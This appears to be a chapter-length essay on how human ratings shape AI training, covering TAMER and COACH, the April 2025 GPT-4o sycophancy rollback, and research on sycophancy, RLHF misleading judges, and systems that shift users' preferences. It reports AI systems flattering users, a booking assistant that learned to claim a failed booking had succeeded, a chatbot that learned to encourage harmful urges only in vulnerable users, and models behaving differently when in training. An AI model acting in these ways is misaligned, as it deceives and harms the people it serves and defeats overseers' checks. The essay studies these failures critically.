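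MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure with a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot. They used many quick rewards to train it to stay when it saw a pink ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. They rewarded it once for staying, and it moved forward. They had designed this test to expose TAMER's weakness, but TAMER also tended to forget earlier lessons in their other tests, so the trainer had to repeat the feedback. A trainer who had to keep repeating his praise might well learn to praise everything lavishly. However, the trainer here was one of the paper's authors, so these tests are weak evidence of how an ordinary person would have reacted.

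These machines were simple by today's standards. The robot chose among five actions using image features that the researchers had built by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH could behave suboptimally even when the feedback followed the advantage function. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for that kind of feedback and two others. Developers of chat assistants can avoid part of the problem by asking people to compare two answers, because a person who has grown used to good answers can still say which is better.

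### Rewards as messages

COACH and TAMER both treat feedback as a comment on what the learner has done, whereas a standard reinforcement learning program tries to collect as much reward as it can. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. Their example is a two-year-old whose parents give him a hug and some candy for using the toilet. The parents may hope that he'll use it again to get more candy, or that he'll take the candy as a sign that using the toilet was correct.

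The two approaches have different results when a task takes several steps. Suppose a dog called Fido must walk four steps along a path to get into the house, and his owner gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido treats the biscuits as messages, he learns the path and goes inside with four biscuits. If he only wants biscuits, he does better to keep stepping forward and back. He gets a biscuit every second step, so he has five after ten steps and can continue indefinitely. Engineers call this a positive reward cycle. His owner could end the cycle by giving a biscuit only when he gets inside, or by punishing each step back enough to cancel the biscuit.

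A teacher who uses rewards as incentives should avoid creating cycles of actions that a learner can repeat for more reward, or remove them when they appear. Ho and colleagues looked for these cycles in three sets of experiments. In the first, people gave feedback on individual actions by virtual dogs. In the second, they taught a virtual dog that the researchers had programmed to improve. In the third, they taught learning programs, some of which tried to maximise their rewards while others treated rewards as signals. Across the experiments, people showed a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as signals. This makes them poor teachers for a reward-maximising program, which can exploit their encouragement without finishing the task.

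People seem to think of punishment in a similar way. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, as long as it communicates something.

None of this contradicts Skinner's account of the trainer, because what a trainer means by a reward is a separate question from what keeps her giving it. Fido's owner may intend each biscuit as a message, but if Fido learns the path, his success can still reinforce her habit of giving biscuits.

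The third set of experiments is more troublesome for Skinner. If a learner's progress reinforces its teacher's methods, a teacher whose program walks in circles to collect rewards should gradually stop rewarding the intermediate steps. The bias towards messages appeared in these experiments too, although even a strong bias leaves room for some adjustment. Skinner could reply that the participants had spent years praising children and other people who understood what the praise meant, and that one session with a program would be unlikely to extinguish a habit that had worked so often.

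A longer experiment could test that reply. For the first few sessions, the program would improve only if trainers praised individual steps, and for the next few, only if they saved their praise for the finished task. The researchers would then switch back, without telling the trainers about any of the changes. If the trainers still adapted their praise after each switch, the program's responses would have changed them.

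## GPT-4o and the users whose approval trained it

Researchers told most of the people in those experiments that they were training something, but someone who clicks the thumbs-up under an answer from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, may do so only because they like the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI used such clicks to help train an update to GPT-4o, its main ChatGPT model at the time. It withdrew the update within days because the updated model was too sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

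### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score r, so that

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means people are equally likely to choose either answer, and a gap of 1 means they choose the better-scoring one about 73 per cent of the time. Developers can calculate the gap from people's choices, because it equals ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that people choose the better-scoring answer.

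Suppose a woman asks an assistant for comments on her business plan, and it could give either of two equally good answers. Both mention the same weaknesses, but one also tells her that her instincts are right. If raters choose the agreeable answer 60 per cent of the time, the log-odds gap between the two answers is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

If the developers adjusted the assistant only to score highly, it might drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model:

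objective = average reward − β × departure

The departure is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the answers the adjusted assistant gives, and β is the weight of the penalty. If the assistant starts by giving the two answers equally often, and p is the share of agreeable answers after training, the developers are looking for the p that maximises

0.4p − β × [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

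The first term favours more agreeable answers, and the second pulls p back towards a half. They balance when ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.4/β, so the odds of an agreeable answer are e^(0.4/β) to 1.

With β at 1, those odds are about 1.5 to 1, and the assistant is agreeable 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters' choices. With β at 0.1, even odds become about 55 to 1 (e^4), and the assistant is agreeable 98 per cent of the time. The plainer answer has almost disappeared, although raters chose it four times in ten and none of them asked for that result.

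Real training often stops short of this optimum, and real answers differ in many ways at once, so 55 to 1 isn't a forecast. But the example shows how ratings can produce a model that flatters even if the raters aren't vain or foolish.

### The April update

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail about the training.

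After teaching a model to imitate good answers, OpenAI trains it by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

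This could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.5 lower on the thumbs data. With the primary signal alone and β at 0.1, a model that started with even odds would favour candour by about 20 to 1. If the thumbs data got 30 per cent of the weight, the odds would fall to about 1.8 to 1. At 50 per cent, the model would favour flattery by about 2.7 to 1. OpenAI did not say what weights it used.

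OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on the thumbs ratings. In April it described them as a normal part of how it taught its models, but in May it described the reward signal based on them as an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood that OpenAI had never before used them as an additional reward. He thought including them at all was "risky".

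OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with those of the old one, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

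The A/B test could hardly have settled the matter, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the update had learned to win approval by flattering people, the test would have shown high approval. A university has the same problem when it uses student ratings to check on lecturers who teach with those ratings in mind.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the model had been validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

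OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to take its testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned an optional trial phase to get early feedback from users. These remedies address the failure fairly directly, but its promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is less convincing, because people can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never contradicts them.

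### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and many people liked it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Some users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, by someone who said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Others had lost a tool they used for work. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reprints a complaint from a user who cancelled a subscription because OpenAI broke a routine built on eight models.

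Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave way and said the company would bring GPT-4o back for paying users and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August it was available by default to all paying users. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman admitted that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated how much" people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, though he thought GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

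In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. By then, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since most users didn't pay and so couldn't.

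Users protested again, sending thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast on which Altman was a guest. Some tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's API, which still offered the model. This time the company kept to its planned retirement date. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

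The protesters' tastes still influenced the models that replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had considered their feedback when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also credit user feedback for changes to the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant.

### Who was shaping whom

Users' approval reinforced GPT-4o's behavior in April, in roughly the engineers' sense, because training made the kinds of answers that earned approval more frequent. But no individual user had much influence. OpenAI decided to use the clicks in training and how much weight to give them, and a person who clicked to approve an answer about pasta didn't know that the click was helping to shape the model's personality.

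GPT-4o clearly affected some of its users too, since they mourned it, which people don't usually do with software. It is harder to say whether its agreeable answers reinforced their habit of talking to it. Skinner's test would be to give some people agreeable answers and others candid ones, then swap the two, and see whether people came back more often when the answers were agreeable. Public complaints can't establish that, because they come from the users who cared most, and some of those users mainly wanted their old workflow.

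When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it was in the position of the father at the supermarket checkout, because giving in ended a loud protest. If that relief had reinforced giving in, the company should have given in sooner the next time. Instead, it waited out the second protest. By then it had given users notice, offered a warmer replacement and learned how few people still used GPT-4o, so the two protests weren't equivalent. Two cases are too few to show whether the first had any lasting effect on how the company responds to protests.

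By William Powers's stricter definition, the protesters briefly controlled whether GPT-4o was available. They wanted to keep it, acted when OpenAI removed it, and got it back for six months. GPT-4o doesn't meet that definition. Its users defended it because of how its answers had already affected them, and nothing suggests that those answers changed in order to keep the model available. OpenAI had by far the most power, because it could end everyone's access on a date it chose. But it needed subscribers, and it restored the model for them, the users who could cancel.

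### What raters reward

Well before the April update, researchers suspected that human ratings encouraged sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now obsolete. In one test, the researchers asked a question and then replied to the answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. In another, when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent.

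To see whether ratings could be responsible, they took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared and had GPT-4 describe how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. They then fitted

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer a has more of a feature, −1 if b does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give that feature. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, but people were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer.

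No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. But in the earlier calculation, even a preference of 56 per cent, with a β of 0.1, would turn even odds into about 11 to 1.

Sharma and colleagues found mixed results when they looked at actual training. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, it became more likely to praise arguments a user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes. But some sycophancy was there before this stage, so ratings can't explain all of it. Two kinds of sycophancy declined when the researchers instead generated up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

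The researchers also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each false answer from 4,096 attempts. Human raters also had more trouble with the harder misconceptions, even though they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and had no reason to feel flattered.

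Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reported a larger analysis in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta. They objected to counting all agreement as sycophancy, since an assistant ought to agree with someone who is right. They therefore used an automatic grader to judge, across three sets of human comparisons, both whether the assistant agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement.

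| Ratings | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers on a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They thought this undermined the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

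The weakness of the preference isn't very reassuring. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in the first two sets, close to the 60 per cent that produced odds of 55 to 1. The argument about appropriateness is better, because a model that learns to agree with people who are right has learned nothing bad, but it doesn't hold everywhere. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost, a bigger margin than for valid factual claims. In Community Alignment, the margin for invalid claims of this kind was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred answers that pushed back.

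Those differences suggest that sycophancy depends on who rates the answers and what developers ask them to do. Someone who goes to a public site to argue about his divorce may vote for the answer that takes his side, while a rater comparing answers for a study of values may be more detached.

The Meta researchers also tested how information about the user affects an assistant's sycophancy. They gave 14 models messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, and put a profile of the supposed user before some of the messages. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Unrelated long text lowered it slightly, so the extra length wasn't the cause. Nobody retrained the models between the two conditions, so an assistant can become more sycophantic without any new ratings. OpenAI responded to the April episode partly by offering more personalisation, although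 it had noticed that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

These figures come from messages written to provoke sycophancy, so they don't measure how often it appears in ordinary conversations. They do show that it could still be provoked after the GPT-4o episode made it widely known.

### Wrong answers that looked right

Users can at least notice flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings could also make mistakes harder to spot. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then paid people to judge the results. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

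After the model's training, the judges approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. They accepted 47.9 per cent of the incorrect programs, up from 29.6 per cent before training. On the story questions, when the reward model was fitted to that task, they accepted 65.1 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41.0 per cent. The judges were still trying, and spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them than before, but the faulty programs could pass those tests.

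Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after examining its code. They found that the code had cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all. A model trained this way can't learn to be right, so it can improve its score only by sounding right. When the researchers repeated the training, the model answered either "A" or "B" about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

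Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and made a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. The original paper's first author had told them that the reward model's information was limited deliberately, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. They replied that those judges had received other help.

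The critics repaired only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. Their objection to the programming experiment is weaker, since its code cut short only about a third of the problems. But they have the stronger argument about the story questions. The original judges did accept more wrong answers, which shows that people can be fooled by a model that has learned to argue but can't check the facts, not that ordinary training on ratings usually produces such a model.

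Even at face value, this isn't the kind of influence Skinner had in mind. The double agent changed how an interviewer behaved, but nobody found that these judges had changed how they judged. They saw more persuasive answers and made more mistakes.

### A thumbs-up from an invented user

The year before OpenAI added thumbs data in 2025, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried something similar. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one scenario, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

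In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In a second version, only 2 per cent of the users did so, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to use the users' background descriptions to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the vulnerable 2 per cent and gave the others good advice.

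Average satisfaction would hide this, because it stays high if 98 users in 100 get good advice and the other two are delighted with bad advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish this chatbot from the original model either. Williams and colleagues tried filtering out harmful conversations before training, which helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant talked more people out of booking instead.

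No real person took part, and the researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so we can't estimate from the results how many real users would. The results show what a training method can do with such users if they exist. The simulated users also never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether months of encouragement would alter what a real person wants.

### How raters differ from animal trainers

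The comparison between a language model and the rat in the student cartoon is weakest when the raters are paid, because they work to instructions. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF had to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Guidelines can also require raters to mark down an answer they find charming, which makes its charm matter less. An assistant usually has no information about the individual rater either, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, it can learn only what works on raters in general. A chatbot that talks to users directly and remembers them has more information about each one.

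A fixed reward model also separates the human raters from the assistant. Once developers have fitted it, it can score huge numbers of answers without getting bored, grateful or fond of the assistant. The assistant may exploit flaws in the reward model, but the scoring rule stays the same until somebody retrains it. The raters never see the assistant's answers during this stage of training, so the assistant can't shape them. It could do so only later, if developers asked them to rate the new version.

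Much of the feedback no longer comes directly from people. Already in 2023, the reward model for Claude 2 combined human judgments of helpfulness with an AI system's judgments of harmlessness. Automatic graders can reward flattery even though they don't feel flattered. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with graders told to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, and compared it with versions whose graders played down those qualities. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the graders valued them. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

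A model may also behave differently when it takes itself to be in training, so good behaviour there doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

Users who rate their own conversations are closer to Skinner's trainers, since they see the answers and deliver the consequence themselves. But a user gets nothing back for clicking thumbs-up. The next update may come weeks later and reflects millions of other people's clicks, so a better answer can't reinforce her habit of rating. A pleasant reply is more likely to reinforce her asking another question.

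OpenAI's staff are the closest equivalent to Skinner. Like him, they had a machine give the rewards and looked at the results. In April 2025 the results were good, and they released the GPT-4o update.

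## AI systems that change the preferences they are meant to satisfy

A thumbs-up records what a user likes when she gives it. If months of agreeable answers have changed her preferences, her ratings may rise, and we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the assistant got better at serving her or made her easier to please.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can't obey both instructions, and choosing between them is harder if it helped to change her mind. Suppose it learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. It may then soothe her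 until she eats badly without guilt. She ends up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that one fixed rule, the reward function, scores everything a system does. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of rules, R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state". This covers anything that affects how she judges an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the situation, s, and the person:

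(s, θ) → (s′, θ′)

To add up the system's score over H steps, somebody has to decide which version of the person does the scoring:

original preference: sum of R_θ(0)

current preference: sum of R_θ(t)

final preference: sum of R_θ(H)

Here θ(0) is her state at the start, θ(t) her state at each step and θ(H) her state at the end.

### Ten weeks with a video app

Suppose an app chooses a woman's videos for ten weeks. She likes documentaries, which are hard to choose well, so she would rate each week of them 0.6. If the app instead mixed celebrity gossip into the first week, she would rate that week only 0.2, but she would develop a taste for gossip, which is easy to supply, and would rate every later week 0.9.

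Ten weeks of documentaries score 6.0. The shift to gossip, with one mixed week at 0.2 and nine weeks of gossip at 0.9, scores 0.2 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.3. By her original taste, each week of gossip is worth only 0.1, so the same ten weeks score 0.2 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.1. By her new taste, the mixed week looks better in retrospect, and if she now gives it 0.7, the total is 8.8.

| Preference that does the scoring | Documentaries throughout | Shift to gossip | Favoured course |
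|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 1.1 | Documentaries |
| Current, week by week | 6.0 | 8.3 | Gossip |
| Final | 6.0 | 8.8 | Gossip |

Scoring an app by the viewer's current preferences rewards it for making a demanding viewer easier to please, even though this standard seems to respect the viewer by letting her judge each week as she lives it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this standard, since each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

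Scoring by final preferences is worse than scoring by current ones, because it ignores the person's earlier objections. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them he rates each showing at +100. If each showing is scored by his preferences at the time, converting him gives a positive total only if the system has more than two steps in which to recover the initial loss. If every showing is scored by his final preferences, the total is positive even after a single step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chat assistants resembles scoring by final preferences, since people rate an answer after they have read it and may have been persuaded by it.

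Serving the original preference has two faults, though it looks safer. First, if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when developers measure his preferences, the system will keep supplying them and will try to draw him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Second, serving the original preference can also change a person. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his ambition will push him into a life he comes to dislike, and then keep him there.

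Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for how a system should behave when preferences change. One treats a single preference as the correct one, but somebody has to decide which. Another uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system, which excludes any improvement the system might bring. The most cautious allows a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will work when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

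### How training can select for influence

The app can change its viewer's preferences without planning to, and without its designers wanting it to. A training method that tries many courses of action and keeps those that score well will find the shift to gossip if the shift scores higher than documentaries over the period measured. Over two weeks, documentaries score 1.2 and the shift scores 1.1. Over three weeks, documentaries score 1.8 and the shift scores 2.0. An obvious precaution is therefore to train the app on short periods, or only on the next click.

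Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this precaution can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a program causes in the data it will later receive. For example, if designers judge a news recommender by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve its score by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable.

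They tested for this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

reward = (1 if it cooperated last round) − ½ × (1 if it cooperates now) − ½

In a game used by Krueger and colleagues, a learner that cooperates loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. The learners were meant to care only about the current round, and so never to cooperate. Simple learners behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. A learner that never cooperates averages −½ a round and one that always does averages 0, so the copying favoured cooperators even though each learner's own training still ignored the future. Renewing only popular lecturers' contracts could change a university's teaching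 in the same way.

Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it represents any investment in changing the future that the designers meant to rule out. In a simulated news service, the copying method improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. A company might get a similar result without the copying method. If it trains each version of an app on the next click but keeps whichever version holds the most users after three months, its choice of version rewards long-term effects that the training leaves out.

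Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner collected the benefit of its investment. This mostly worked in the game, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to a fifth of the time. It didn't work well in the simulated news service.

Short periods also have drawbacks, even when they remove slow influence. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the click comes immediately and the loss of the reader's trust comes later. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer periods. They add that a short-sighted system is less capable in general, since some useful tasks, such as teaching a difficult idea, take many steps.

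### Whether recommenders change their users

The readers in the simulated news service changed because the programmers wrote the simulation that way. With real users, it is hard to tell whether anyone has changed. Suppose a site has 80 moderate readers and 20 extreme ones, and it starts recommending angrier articles. If 60 of the moderates leave, the share of extreme readers rises from 20 to 50 per cent, though no reader has changed their mind. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this change in the audience from a change in what each reader wants. A study has to follow the same people over time to tell the two apart.

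Most of the research concerns echo chambers, in which a system keeps recommending content that agrees with a user until his views harden. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found such effects, and several studies that found the opposite. One 2024 paper, by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, is on both lists. "Echo chambers exist! (but they're full of opposing views)" is listed among the studies that found such effects. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* also reports that systematic reviews haven't reached a definite conclusion.

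Part of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. Logs of recommendations and clicks record what a system offered and what people chose from it. A woman who watches gossip because the app stopped showing her documentaries may still prefer documentaries. To find out, a researcher would have to offer her both again. If she goes straight back to documentaries, the app changed what she watched but not what she prefers.

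### Judgements that moved towards the machine's

Experiments with people provide clearer evidence of change, although they have mostly measured judgements rather than preferences. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

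The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose that 53 per cent of the answers are "sad" and a program can find no other pattern in them. It will be right in 53 per cent of cases if it always answers "sad", but in only about 50.2 per cent (0.53² + 0.47²) if it guesses "sad" at random 53 per cent of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers with this slight bias, it classified every set as sad.

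They then had a new group judge 300 sets of faces, seeing the network's answer for each set after giving their own. Beforehand, these participants had shown no overall bias, choosing "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the network, they chose it 50.7 per cent of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4 per cent in the last. These figures count only the answers participants gave before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they weren't copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

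Human partners were also less biased than the network, so the comparison alone doesn't show that people defer to machines. Glickman and Sharot therefore swapped the labels for two more groups. People who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person ended at 55.3 per cent, and people who saw human answers labelled as AI ended at 54.6 per cent. Both the content of the answers and their label seem to influence people.

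In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a display were moving to the right, working with three programs for 30 trials each. One program overestimated by about 25 percentage points. When people worked with it, their own average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Working with an accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally.

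These effects appeared quickly, but the trials measured them only while people were working with the AI, so they can't show whether anyone still saw faces as sadder a week later. The feedback loop was also incomplete, because one group of people trained the network, and the network influenced a different group without then learning from them.

### Conversations that users rated highly

In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues examined what people want to do about a quarrel, which is closer to a preference. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises their findings. Flattering answers were common across leading models, and could make people less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also increased users' trust in the assistant, preference for it and dependence on it. Ratings would then favour the assistant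 that did the harm. But a person who feels less inclined to apologise may still do so later, so a change in intention is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025. The models looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140. Moderate or severe risks of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

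Some users asked the assistant what to text a partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, and the researchers recorded phrases such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words against their own values, and in these conversations users often expressed regret. Users thus approved of harmful conversations less often than average when they had noticed the harm and more often when they hadn't, as one would expect from Carroll and colleagues' criticism of final preferences.

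The study can't show that Claude changed anyone's preferences, because it didn't follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who already believes her colleagues are plotting against her may give a thumbs-up because the assistant agreed, and leave no more convinced than when she arrived. The researchers also couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed or different people had started giving ratings.

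For one test, they wrote 360 conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, and had a standard reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. This selection did not change the share of harmful answers much. The reward model didn't translate users' approval into strong encouragement to influence them, but it didn't discourage influence either.

### Opinions that come back as evidence

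An assistant that learns from its users can also return their own opinions to them. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that a local school is bad, and it learns from what she and her neighbours say. When she later hears from it that the school is bad, she may count this as independent confirmation. Qiu and colleagues modelled a group of users who each gather their own imperfect evidence about some quantity, tell an AI their estimate and hear its combined estimate in return. The group fails to reach the truth when

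number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's opinion and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Below the threshold, new evidence eventually corrects everyone, but above it, repeated opinions accumulate faster than the evidence and the group becomes certain of something false.

The users in this model never realize that the AI is learning from them, and nothing they learn makes them trust it less. Real people check some facts, and AI systems have sources other than their users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people also tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows, so having many users doesn't guarantee that the threshold is passed.

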